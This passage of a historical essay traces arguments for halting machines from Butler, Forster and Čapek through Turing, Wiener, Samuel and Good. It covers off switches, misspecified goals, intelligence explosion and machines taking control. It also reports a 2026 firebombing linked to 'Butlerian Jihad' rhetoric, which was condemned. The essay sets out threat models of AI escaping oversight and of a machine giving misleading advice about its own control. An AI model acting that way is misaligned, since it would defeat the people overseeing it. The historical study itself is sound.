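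Butler gave Darwin several reasons for hiding his target. The novel already contained as much religious heresy as he thought it could bear. An explanation would have made the argument less plausible and less amusing. He also said that people think harder about a puzzle, as they do about advertisements that ask "Where is Eliza?" In the *Preface to Second Edition*, dated June 1872, he again denied laughing at Darwin. He professed surprise that no reviewer had thought of the book at which such a "specious misuse of analogy" would most naturally be aimed, but he still did not name it.

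These statements agree, but they are not independent evidence. Butler made both within about a month, the first to a man he admired and feared he had offended. His targeting of the bishop also doesn't explain why he wrote about machines in the first place, since by his own account he had the idea before he chose the target. Still, the professor's horror of non-human ancestors supports Butler's version, because no admirer of Darwin could have written that passage in earnest.

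Butler may have been more serious about the other side of the debate, the critic's view of machines as limbs. In the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901, he traced the theory of *Life and Habit* to this view and called the theory "quite sound". This is some evidence that he took the limb view seriously, though he vouched only for the theory it led to.

*Death by Mangle* (Gillott, 2011) makes a different case that the ban has a serious purpose, based on Butler's choice of a mangle as the oldest machine to be banned. In novels and magazines of the period, a mangle is often a poor household's last means of avoiding the workhouse, because its owner could earn a living by taking in washing. In George Eliot's story "Janet's Repentance", a woman who sells her mangle can no longer support herself. Erewhon punishes people for being poor, so a ban on mangles would push more of them into the hospital,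 which is a place of punishment there. Gillott reads this as a comment on the Poor Law of 1834, which forced the poor into workhouses.

That much is plausible, since Butler does say that washerwomen used the mangle. Gillott also argues that the ban expresses a eugenic vision that Butler shared, in which people too weak or slow for other work lose the machine they relied on. The evidence for this is weaker. The Erewhonians banned only "a certain kind of mangle", so washerwomen may have been able to go on using an older kind. And the fear that machines would preserve the unfit comes from the critic, who wanted to keep the machines and lost. The stated reason for the ban was simply that the mangle was dangerous. Gillott himself quotes an 1866 factory report on a worker who caught his arm in the cog wheels of a mangle and died eight hours later, so Butler may have meant the danger more literally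 than either theory suggests.

Butler probably did not want anyone to destroy machines. But he may have made a good argument by accident while showing how bad arguments work, and later readers, including the mathematician Alan Turing, took the warning more seriously than Butler said he did. Butler's letter to Darwin suggests a fair test of the warning, which is to remove the analogies and see what remains. Without the analogies to the potato and the clover, there is little reason to expect conscious machines. The claims about competition and dependence hardly need the analogies, because they are about how people behave.

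### How the ban ended

Nearly thirty years later, Butler sent his narrator, now named Higgs, back to Erewhon in *Erewhon Revisited Twenty Years Later* (1901). Higgs remembers his first visit and leaves his watch in a saddle-bag before he crosses the pass. The precaution is unnecessary, since almost the first people he meets are two professors, one of whom is carrying a watch exactly like the one that had got him into trouble.

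Higgs had escaped from Erewhon in a balloon, and in his absence the Erewhonians had come to worship him as a god called the Sunchild, believing that horses had drawn him up to heaven. The King, furious about the escape, resisted recognising the new religion for some time. When he finally agreed, one of his conditions was the repeal of the laws against machinery. He hoped to appease the Queen, who badly wanted a watch, and he expected freer use of machines to bring in more revenue. The scholars of Bridgeford fought the repeal hard, but they accepted it because the settlement also gave their allies, the managers of the Musical Banks (Butler's satire on the churches), official authority over the new religion.

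A watch, some taxes and a deal between the King and the clergy were enough to end a law that had survived a civil war and several centuries of peace, and nobody had to refute the professor's argument for it. The people who might have defended the ban still disliked machines, but they wanted something else more, and the warnings of danger were by then centuries old. The law had also depended heavily on everyone's indifference, since no separate body existed to keep it in force once a few powerful people stood to gain from machinery.

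Higgs hears this history from Mr Balmy, a devout believer in the Sunchild, as they walk to the dedication of a temple. They pass a procession of workmen from the Fairmead iron and steel works carrying a banner with the words "Science as well as Sunchildism". Mr Balmy is horrified. He expects the repeal to have far worse consequences, but the ones he describes are all religious. He complains that factories breed unbelief and that people have begun to pay too much attention to the balloon and too little to the miracle.

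## Forster, Čapek, the Bishop of Ripon and Herbert's Dune (1909–1965)

The Erewhonians made political decisions to give up their machines and later to take them back. In "The Machine Stops", a 1909 short story by the English novelist E. M. Forster, the machinery that keeps people alive breaks down without anyone deciding to stop it, and almost everyone dies.

Forster acknowledged a debt to Butler in a 1944 essay about *Erewhon*, which he chose as a book that had influenced him. He meant its influence on his writing in general, but "The Machine Stops" seems to echo the novel. Its characters each own a single book, a manual called the Book of the Machine, and Butler had titled a chapter "The Book of the Machines". Forster himself, however, described the story as a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's early visions of a perfect future.

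### A repair system in need of repair

In Forster's future, people live underground, each alone in a six-sided cell. The Machine brings them air, food, light, music and conversation, so they rarely need to leave. Vashti, who lectures on music, is content with this, but her son Kuno is not, and he climbs to the surface without permission. The Mending Apparatus, the Machine's repair system, drags him back. Some years later he tells his mother that the Machine is stopping, and she thinks the idea absurd.

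The decline begins with faults in the recorded music. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which says it will forward her complaint in its turn. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) points out that people get used to the bad music and the smelly bath water, much as they had settled for "good enough" in everything else. Then the beds stop appearing when sleepers call for them. The committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair, and a well-known lecturer replies that of course nobody will press a complaint now. The light fades and the air turns foul. When the communication system fails, people who have not touched one another for years crowd into the tunnels in a panic, and Vashti and Kuno die among them.

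Nobody can repair the Machine because nobody understands all of it. Its designers left full instructions, but each of their successors mastered only a part. Butler's professor had argued that giving up machines requires a greater sacrifice every year. Forster adds that people may also lose the knowledge they would need to give them up safely, or even to keep them running. This can happen without the Machine becoming intelligent. It has no plans and never tries to rule anyone, although people have begun to worship it. The dependence argument therefore doesn't require the succession argument to be true.

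The disaster in the story requires one system that supplies everything to everyone and has no substitute, so it is a stretch to call the story a prophecy of the decay we now face, as an essay in UnHerd does. A society with several separate systems could lose one and survive. An engineer might reasonably conclude from the story that people should keep spare parts and train more repairers rather than stop the machines.

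Forster does not propose a halt either. Kuno has seen a few people living on the surface and expects them to carry on. Vashti fears that some fool will start the Machine again. Kuno answers that humanity has learnt its lesson. But the people who learnt it are dying around him, and the survivors on the surface never had a Machine to give up.

### Helena burns the formula

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, published in 1920, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. His Robots are living creatures that a factory assembles from artificial flesh. They cannot reproduce, and they wear out after about twenty years. The factory can replace them only because it has a manuscript in which the inventor, old Rossum, recorded how to make the living material.

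Helena Glory comes to the factory's island to plead for better treatment of the Robots, and marries the general manager, Harry Domin. Ten years later, Robots do most of the world's work, governments have armed them as soldiers, and women have stopped having children. Helena has persuaded the company's physiologist, Dr Gall, to make some of the Robots more like people. She hoped this would stop them from hating humans, but Gall comes to think it made them realise they were superior.

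Helena burns the manuscript. She explains afterwards that she wanted to put an end to the factory because no more children were being born, which she found terrible. She thought people had become superfluous because they no longer had to work. Her motive is closer to the dependence argument than to a fear of being killed, although she has just read newspaper reports of Robot soldiers massacring civilians.

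She does not tell the directors. That same day they learn that the Robots of the world have risen and that the island is surrounded. Busman, the commercial director, proposes trading the manuscript for safe passage, since the Robots need it to make more Robots. The others agree, and Helena confesses only after Domin goes to fetch it. The Robots storm the house and kill everyone except Alquist, the head of construction, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

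Burning the manuscript ten years earlier might have been an excellent policy, because there was one factory, one copy of the formula, and no rival company that could have taken over. By the time Helena acts, there are millions of armed Robots, and they don't need the formula to kill people. Burning it only ensures that the Robots will eventually die out, and it destroys the one thing the humans could trade.

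But it is less clear that she was wrong. Busman's bargain would have saved a handful of people by giving the Robots the means to multiply indefinitely. Without it, if enough humans had survived elsewhere, they could have waited twenty years for the Robots to die out and then reclaimed the world. Čapek rules this out by making Alquist the last man alive. The Robots beg him to rediscover the formula, but he fails because he is a builder, not a scientist. The play ends with two Robots who have fallen in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

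The play also explains why nobody stopped making Robots earlier. While the directors wait for the attack, they argue about who is to blame. Busman says that demand determined how many Robots the company made, so everybody who wanted one shares the responsibility. Domin, who had not considered making fewer Robots, had planned how to prevent another revolt when he still believed that this one had failed. He would build a factory in every country, each making Robots of a different colour and language, so that they would hate one another too much to unite.

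### A ten-year holiday for the laboratories

On 4 September 1927 the Bishop of Ripon, Edward Burroughs, preached to members of the British Association for the Advancement of Science during its annual meeting in Leeds. He spoke about science in general and did not mention machines that might think or replace people. His sermon belongs in this history because he suggested a fixed-term moratorium on the research from which new machines come.

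Burroughs thought that people's power over nature was growing faster than their ability to use it well. Papers Past's *Bishop's Hint to Scientists*, a newspaper report from that November, quotes him as saying that people could get on very happily if aviation, wireless and television advanced no further. He then suggested, "at the risk of being lynched by some of my hearers", that closing every physical and chemical laboratory for ten years would not necessarily make people outside science less happy. The scientists could spend their energy on "recovering the lost art of getting on together" and on finding a way for everyone to make ends meet.

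The bishop's suggestion was narrower than the headlines implied. According to The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927), he exempted all physiological research, so doctors could have continued their work. But he did not say who would close the laboratories or how scientists would recover the art of getting on together. The Spectator called the proposal "not very practical" but considered the idea behind it highly respectable.

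Burroughs later played down his suggestion. Collins (1978), in *The British Association for the Advancement of Science and Public Attitudes*, quotes a 1930 letter in which the bishop protested that he had made the remark "with a broad smile". Butler had said much the same to Darwin about his machines, and Burroughs's letter should be read with similar caution because he was writing to the physicist Robert Millikan, one of his sharpest critics. He probably never expected anyone to close a laboratory, but his worry seems to have been sincere, since he told the *Evening Standard* soon afterwards that "we cannot get on without a change of mind in man".

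Some replies were only jokes. Time's *At Leeds* reports that the physicist Sir Oliver Lodge compared the bishop to his grandmother, who had been alarmed by trains going at forty miles an hour. One newspaper commented that Burroughs "can hardly have been serious"; Time attributes this to the *New York Times* and Collins to *The Times* of London. The Association's president, Sir Arthur Keith, had just given an address defending Darwin's account of human descent, and he took the sermon for a bitter attack on it. *No Rest* (Sun, Auckland, 1927) quotes his answer that "we cannot rest. Nothing can rest." But The Spectator pointed out that the sermon did not mention Darwinism.

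The proposal caused a wide stir in the United States, as Kevles (1969) recounts in *Spokesman for Science in the Twenties*. The *Chicago Evening Post* sympathised, saying that science had been leading people "rather a giddy chase" for two or three decades. Millikan called the proposal "impossible and foolish". He also dismissed the fear that people might blow themselves up with atomic energy, because he believed the Creator had put some foolproof elements into his handiwork.

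Millikan was wrong about the atom, and his mistake makes the bishop's suggestion look better than it did in 1927. If every physics laboratory had closed for ten years, James Chadwick would not have discovered the neutron in 1932, and physicists would probably not have split the uranium nucleus by the end of 1938. Nobody could have known this at the time, and Burroughs did not claim to. A delay would have helped only if laboratories in every country had taken part.

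Other scientists gave more substantial reasons for refusing. Sir William Bragg, the Association's next president, said in 1928 that a ten-year holiday would be impossible because nobody could prevent interested men from making inquiries. Papers Past's *Science Must Go On* also reports his claim that modern industry was feeding and clothing millions who would otherwise die. This is the dependence argument, but it applies better to the factories of 1928 than to the laboratories, since closing the laboratories would not have stopped the factories.

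Sir James Jeans, an astronomer and physicist, argued as president of the British Association in 1934 that a country that halted science would soon fall behind in industry, defence and even culture. In *James Jeans addresses the British Association in 1934, Part 2*, he says that people who long for a land where invention is a crime, "as it was in Erewhon", forget that the Erewhonians had no scientific competitors for trade and no need to protect themselves against bombs, blockade or invasion.

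This is a good answer to anyone who wants one country to stop alone. But Burroughs had spoken of every laboratory, and Jeans doesn't discuss what would happen if all countries stopped together. In the 1930s no body could have arranged this or checked compliance, so the omission may not have seemed important. Jeans thought the remedy for the misuse of science was more science, especially psychology, along with birth control and eugenics.

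The economist Sir Josiah Stamp took a position between the two. He worried about inventions that put people out of work, and he wanted to manage their arrival rather than prevent it. Time's *Science Advancement at Aberdeen* reports his complaint that scientists were chaotic in their discoveries and should introduce them under conditions that "we could control". The article sets this beside Jeans's remark that no one can control the direction in which science will advance, as if the two men had been arguing.

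No laboratory closed, but the sermon had a lasting effect on how scientists spoke in public. Collins finds that from 1927 the Association's president was almost obliged to spend part of his address on the benefits of science. References to the ten-year holiday continued to appear in its proceedings until the Second World War. The historian Carroll Pursell, whom Collins quotes, thought that scientists had either vastly overestimated the support for a moratorium or found it useful to keep attacking a proposal that had already failed.

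### The Butlerian Jihad

In *Dune* (1965), by the American novelist Frank Herbert, a ban on thinking machines has lasted for thousands of years. People travel between the stars without computers, which their ancestors destroyed in a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad. The novel's glossary describes the revolt as a crusade against computers, thinking machines and conscious robots that went on for almost a century. Its chief commandment survives in their scripture, the Orange Catholic Bible. The young hero, Paul Atreides, recites it as "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a man's mind."

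The commandment's wording is open to argument. The Reverend Mother who is testing Paul tells him that the text should have forbidden machines that "counterfeit" a human mind. Unlike Butler's letter of 1863, the commandment distinguishes between kinds of machine. It permits spaceships and weapons and forbids only machines that do the work of thinking, so obeying it does not require a return to the Middle Ages. But a pocket calculator does some of that work, and the commandment alone does not settle whether it is forbidden. The glossary adds that two planets with advanced machine industries, Ix and Richese, escaped the worst of the Jihad.

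People do the computers' work instead. Mentats are trained to calculate and reason like computers. The pilots of the Spacing Guild, which has a monopoly on travel between the stars, steer by taking a drug called spice that lets them glimpse the future. The Reverend Mother thinks the revolt did people good because it took away a crutch and forced human minds to develop. But this society has swapped one dependence for another, since the Guild cannot work without spice, which comes from a single planet. Paul wins the imperial throne by threatening to destroy the supply. His threat works because he still has something to withhold, whereas in Čapek's play Helena had already burned what the humans could have bargained with.

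In a passage quoted in *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?* (Settecase, 2024), the Reverend Mother says that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, "but that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". She objects to what some people did to others, which is closer to Butler's worry about the rich and their extra limbs than to his war to the death. An appendix to the novel gives another slogan of the Jihad, "Man may not be replaced", so the novel also contains the succession argument, though Herbert says little about it. The version many readers assume, a war against machines that had enslaved humanity, comes mostly from prequels that his son Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson began to publish in 2002.

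The evidence that the Butlerian Jihad is named after Samuel Butler is circumstantial. Herbert does not explain the name in the novel, and prequels published decades later attribute it to a new character called Serena Butler. But Butler had imagined a violent revolt against machines, followed by a lasting ban, in *Erewhon*, and Herbert used his surname for a revolt and ban of the same kind. This would be a remarkable coincidence, and most people who discuss the question reasonably assume that Herbert chose the name deliberately.

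The phrase has since become a slogan in arguments about AI, though people use it to mean different things. Settecase, writing in July 2024, answers the question in his title with "kind of" and suggests shunning generative AI, which produces text and images. In May 2026 McBryde and Syndekit, in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, described the phrase as turning from a literary metaphor into "a kind of political vocabulary", and joked that the Pope had declared the Jihad in his new encyclical. In September 2026 CounterVortex's podcast episode *Whither the Butlerian Jihad?* applied the phrase to the growing protests against AI and named Samuel Butler and Herbert as prophets of the present trouble.

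McBryde worried that the slogan would lead to violence. He was thinking of an attack on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. The authorities have accused a twenty-year-old man, who had written about "our impending extinction", according to court documents described in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on the chat service Discord. His stated fear was that AI would wipe people out, which is not the reason the Reverend Mother gives for the Jihad.

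The previous December, he had written on the Discord server of the campaign group PauseAI that it was "time to actually act". A moderator warned him that the group would ban anyone who called for violence (The Decoder, *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*, 2026). PauseAI and another group, Stop AI, both condemned the attack and told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that the suspect had never been a member.

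## Turing, Wiener and Good: warnings from the first computer scientists (1947–1965)

Butler, Forster and Čapek wrote about machines that nobody knew how to build. By the end of the 1940s, engineers in Britain and the United States had built working electronic computers, and some of the people who understood them best began to issue warnings. The British mathematician Alan Turing had described a universal computing machine in 1936. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. I. J. Good, a British statistician, had worked with Turing on German codes during the war. All three thought machines might one day escape human control, but none asked for a general ban.

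Newspapers were spreading alarm before Turing, Wiener or Good gave any warnings. In October 1946 Lord Mountbatten said in a speech that scientists thought they could develop an "electronic brain". *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2018) describes how reporters reacted over the next few years, predicting that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and finding a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

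In a letter to *The Times*, the physicist Douglas Hartree tried to reassure readers that computing machines could do only what people instructed them to do. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, Turing agreed that people had so far used computers in this way, but he asked whether they always had to. He divided the staff of a future computer into masters, who would write its instructions, and servants, who would feed it with cards. He expected the machine to take over both jobs in time. He thought the masters might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish", and he called this reaction a real danger because he worried that experts would hold the machines back.

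### Turing's broadcasts of 1951

Turing told *The Times* in June 1949 that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with the human intellect in any field. A Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, wrote to the paper urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He thought that even materialists would feel they had to guard against hostile machines, as Butler's Erewhonians had. This was a mild demand, since scientists could have met it without stopping the work.

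Turing gave two talks on BBC radio in 1951. In the first, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May, he argued that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, any digital computer does. He then asked where people would be if a machine could think more intelligently than they do. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

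Turing compared the danger from machines to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us. He said that hardly anyone disputed this could happen in theory, but that people had lived with these animals for so long, without their getting much cleverer, that nobody worried about it any more. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. That made it "remote but not astronomically remote" and a fair cause for anxiety.

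The remark about the power supply is an early mention of the off switch as a means of control. Turing assumed only for the sake of argument that it would work. His subject was human pride, and a species that has to rely on an off switch to control its machines can no longer claim to be the cleverest.

Turing gave the second talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme where a panel debated each guest's presentation. He went further than in the first talk, arguing that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, he said, and they could grow cleverer by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect them "to take control" sooner or later, as in *Erewhon*.

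Immortality and conversation are good reasons to expect machines to accumulate knowledge quickly, since people have to teach each generation from the beginning. But a machine could know far more than its owner and still do what the owner wanted, so neither is a reason to expect machines to take control. Turing offered no mechanism for that, whereas Butler's professor had at least described one, in which owners compete by relying on ever better machines.

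Turing predicted great opposition to building such machines, unless religious toleration had advanced considerably since Galileo's time. He said intellectuals would also object, for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably wrong about this, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

### Whether Turing was joking

Turing's scripts are full of jokes, and scholars disagree about what the jokes are for. The Aperiodical reports that no recording of his voice survives, so nobody can settle the question by listening to him. One of its writers made a new recording of the May talk by reading the script aloud.

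The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited a standard collection of Turing's papers, wrote of these passages in 2004, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), Proudfoot called Turing's response to such fears "gentle mockery", though with "a serious edge". She noticed that he seemed almost to welcome the humiliation. The post from Oxford University Press makes the strongest claim, that Turing was satirising both those who dreaded intelligent machines and those who expected wonders from them.

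Some evidence supports this. Turing told *The Times* that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading passages of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". But Gandy also said Turing wrote the paper as propaganda, to persuade people to take the intelligence of computers seriously.

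The case for reading Turing's warning as mockery depends partly on careless quotation. According to the Oxford post, Turing signalled that his remark about pigs and rats was ironic by citing Butler's satire, but he made the remark in one talk and cited *Erewhon* in the other. The post also reports that he called the prospect "remote", and leaves out "but not astronomically remote". Both the post and Proudfoot quote the comparison with pigs and rats without the next sentences, in which Turing explains that the machines are a nearer danger. Those sentences make the comparison part of an argument. A mention of *Erewhon* is not a reliable sign of irony either. Turing's mother recalled that he was particularly fond of the book, and she thought it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine.

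The talks are more plausibly satire with a serious target, intellectuals who think too highly of themselves. Turing made the same point in four different years, so he was probably serious about it. In a 1948 report he wrote that intellectual people were as unwilling as anyone to admit that mankind could have rivals, and had more to lose. In 1950 he called this attitude the "Heads in the Sand" objection, and again thought it would be strongest among intellectuals. Some admirers also see a political hope in this, that machines would take power away from the educated and spread it more widely. They may be right, but they infer it from his asides, and Turing never said it outright.

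Turing's forecast was probably sincere, but his jokes suggest that he did not dread the outcome very much, so he had little reason to ask anyone to stop. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) ends with the hope that machines will eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields.

People who raise the "Heads in the Sand" objection say that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so one must hope they are impossible. Turing replied that such people need consolation more than refutation. His reply is sound as a point about what is possible, because a dreadful thing can still happen. But the dreadfulness of an outcome can be an excellent reason not to bring it about, and Turing did not consider whether it was one here.

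### Wiener keeps a paper to himself

Wiener spent part of the war working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns, and Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* traces cybernetics to that work. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a report Wiener had written for a government committee. Wiener refused in a letter that *The Atlantic Monthly* published in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels".

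Scholars had customarily given information to anyone who seriously wanted it, but Wiener wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so was no longer necessarily innocent. He argued that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would do nothing to protect American ones. He did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

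Wiener's refusal was relinquishment by one man, half a century before Joy used the word. It needed no treaty or inspectors because Wiener was restricting only himself. He knew it would do almost nothing to stop missiles. He told the man who had requested the report that he could get it from the government with enough effort, and described his own refusal as a protest for form's sake. He wanted other scientists to see the letter and decide what they would do in his place.

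The letter concerned what people would do with missiles and said nothing about machines overtaking anyone. Wiener soon had to decide what to do about cybernetics as a whole, and he rejected suppression. In a passage from his book *Cybernetics* (1948), reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he admitted that the founders of the field stood in a moral position that was "not very comfortable". He argued that they could not suppress the new techniques, and that trying would only leave the work to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. The best they could do was make sure the public understood the work and keep their own efforts to subjects far from war and exploitation, such as physiology.

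This is a version of the competition argument in which unscrupulous people carry on after scrupulous ones drop out. It also counts against Wiener's refusal to share the missile paper, since a less scrupulous mathematician could have helped instead. Wiener seems to have separated what he was willing to do from what he could hope to prevent. This position is consistent, but it offers very little to someone who wants the technology stopped.

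### A machine faster than its operator

Wiener gave his main warning about machines in a Chicago lecture in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He disagreed with those who dismissed Butler's predictions. Many did so because they believed that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and took this to mean that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener thought the new machines did a certain amount of thinking, unlike those of Butler's day, which had only power.

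Wiener's example was a program that played checkers. The simplest kind scores each possible move by giving fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. A learning program also periodically reviews past games and changes the weights to those that would have best fitted the winning games. Wiener said that after ten to twenty hours of learning, the program could beat the man who programmed it. It was still clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy throughout.

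The programmer of such a checkers machine no longer knows the reasons for many of its moves. He can eventually work them out, but perhaps not until long after the game is over. Wiener feared the same delay in more important matters, because criticism of a machine is useless if it comes after the machine has finished.

Turing had mentioned turning off the power. Wiener explained that a switch might not be enough, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly well but who falls because he cannot sense his body's position.

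From this Wiener drew a conclusion that people working on AI safety still cite. If people use a machine that acts so fast and so irrevocably that they cannot interfere once they have started it, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

In Wiener's examples, people meet disaster by getting exactly what they asked for. The owner of an automatic bottle factory sets it to maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a vast stock of bottles he cannot sell. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. A machine trained on war games might follow a policy that wins on points and destroys the country. Wiener had been making this argument for at least ten years. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI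 Doomer* quotes an essay he wrote for *The New York Times* in 1949, which the editor rejected. In it, he predicted that machines would do what people asked of them, "not what we ought to ask them to do".

The argument is strong because it does not require the machine to be conscious, rebellious or even very intelligent, and the bottle factory is none of these. Because the argument applies only under certain conditions, it also indicates what would help, such as slower machines, better information for the operator, or actions that people can undo. Dafoe wrote in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Wiener had stated the problem clearly and that it remained unsolved.

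The article's comparison of intelligent machines to slaves is weaker. Wiener argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman master. But a slave has wishes of his own before anyone enslaves him, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would acquire wishes simply by becoming more capable. He nevertheless concluded that as machines improved, "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler" came nearer.

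Wiener ended by denying that it is always better to rush ahead with new powers, and he asked scientists to use their full imagination to consider where those powers might lead. He stopped short of the obvious advice, which is not to start a machine if people can neither specify its purpose properly nor interrupt it.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whom McBride (2017), in *Scientists in silico?*, credits with coining the term "machine learning", wrote the checkers program. He objected to Wiener's interpretation of it and replied in *Science* in September 1960, using Wiener's title with the words "A Refutation" added.

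Samuel said that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, contrary to Wiener, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or are derived from them by rules the programmer supplied. He allowed that a program might one day change its own rules, or that one machine might design a better one, but only after someone had told it how to proceed. However far such machines advanced, he thought, there would always be a complete gap between carrying out human wishes and having a will of one's own.

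Samuel had the stronger argument on the question of will. A program that beats a man at checkers has not escaped his control, though Wiener had suggested it had, and Samuel could have switched his program off whenever he liked. His reply also refutes the comparison of machines with slaves.

Samuel's objection that machines only follow instructions does not answer Wiener's bottle factory example. Wiener's main argument already assumes that the machine does what people tell it to do, and that the trouble arises because they told it the wrong thing. To refute Wiener, Samuel needed to show that people could specify their purposes correctly, or that they would always notice a mistake in time to stop the machine.

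Arthur Samuel's own results are also hard to reconcile with his slogan that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reports that a computer can learn in eight or ten hours to play better than the person who wrote its program. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without knowing how much weight each deserved or even whether it counted for or against a player. The program found the weights. They followed from the rules and the games, so in one sense everything that came out had gone in. But nobody had put in the weights themselves, which matters to an operator who wants to know what the machine will do next.

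Samuel saw one possible exception to his refutation. Engineers were experimenting with neural nets, machines made of many simple elements whose connections change with experience. He wrote that nobody would know the internal connections of a large net, so its behaviour would be unpredictable and potentially dangerous. The largest nets of 1960 were closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, and he did not consider them a threat. If practical machines of this type appeared, he said, people would have to examine the implications much more closely than he or Wiener had. Today's leading AI systems are neural nets, so on his own terms his refutation does not cover them.

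Samuel did not soften towards Wiener. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In a commentary for the mathematician P. R. Masani on one of Wiener's older papers (Samuel, 1981), he praised the Wiener of 1952 as level-headed but accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Wiener had said in 1952 that the dangers came from human stupidity, not from any will in the machine. Samuel thought this was still true and that Wiener had abandoned the view.

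### An irreversible piece of knowledge

Wiener still saw a danger in February 1964, when he told U.S. News & World Report in the interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that it was essentially intellectual laziness. If people turned out to be less clever than their machines, he said, that would not be assassination by the machine: "That will be suicide." He thought people were using computers intelligently in about a tenth of cases.

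The magazine also put the question of a halt directly to Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Wiener also taught. Fano answered, "You can never stop these things." He said that trying to do so was like trying to keep a river from the sea, and that the sensible course was to build dams and control the flow. He added that nobody would think of banning knives because people can kill with them. The knife comparison is fair for misuse, but it doesn't address Wiener's worry that a machine could keep acting faster than its owner can react.

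Wiener called computers "an irreversible piece of knowledge", like the fruit that Adam and Eve ate, and said nobody could now remove the possibility of using them. But people could still decide whether to use them in a given case, and it might sometimes be wiser not to. He said that "more than once, advance has been restrained in the past", and that people who invent a new weapon need not use it immediately. He particularly wanted to keep machines from deciding when to start a nuclear war, because nobody had any experience of one from which to program them.

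This is closer to a case for restriction than anything in the 1960 article, but Wiener, who died the next month, did not say who would do the restraining.

### Good and the last invention

Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of the paper is about how to build one, including a long discussion of memory and meaning in the brain. The passage that made it famous is only a few sentences long.

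1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
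5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first three steps are hard to fault, because they follow largely from the definition. "Unquestionably" is harder to defend, because Good identified a process that could run very fast but did not show how fast it would run. A machine that can design a better one does not necessarily set off an explosion. Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, and the new machines might need factories and experiments that take as long as ever. Large teams design computers, so a machine that outdoes any single person might not outdo the organisation that built it.

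Good also expected an ultraintelligent machine too soon, thinking it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. His guess that it would use a very large artificial neural net was much better. Samuel had excluded that type of machine from his reassurances.

The fear of ultraintelligent machines is about a century older than Good's paper, although Floridi dates it to that paper in *Should we be afraid of AI?* Good added the idea that the machines would improve themselves. In Butler's account, people improved the machines, so they could in principle stop. Good's process no longer needs people once it is under way, so anyone who wants a halt has to get it before the first such machine exists.

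Good's condition about docility requires the machine to tell people how to control it. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)* shortens this to "docile enough… to keep under control", which sounds like a requirement that the machine be tame. Under Good's full wording, people would need to trust the machine's advice before they had any independent way of controlling it, and a machine that was not docile could give bad advice. Good did not explain how anyone would tell good advice from bad.

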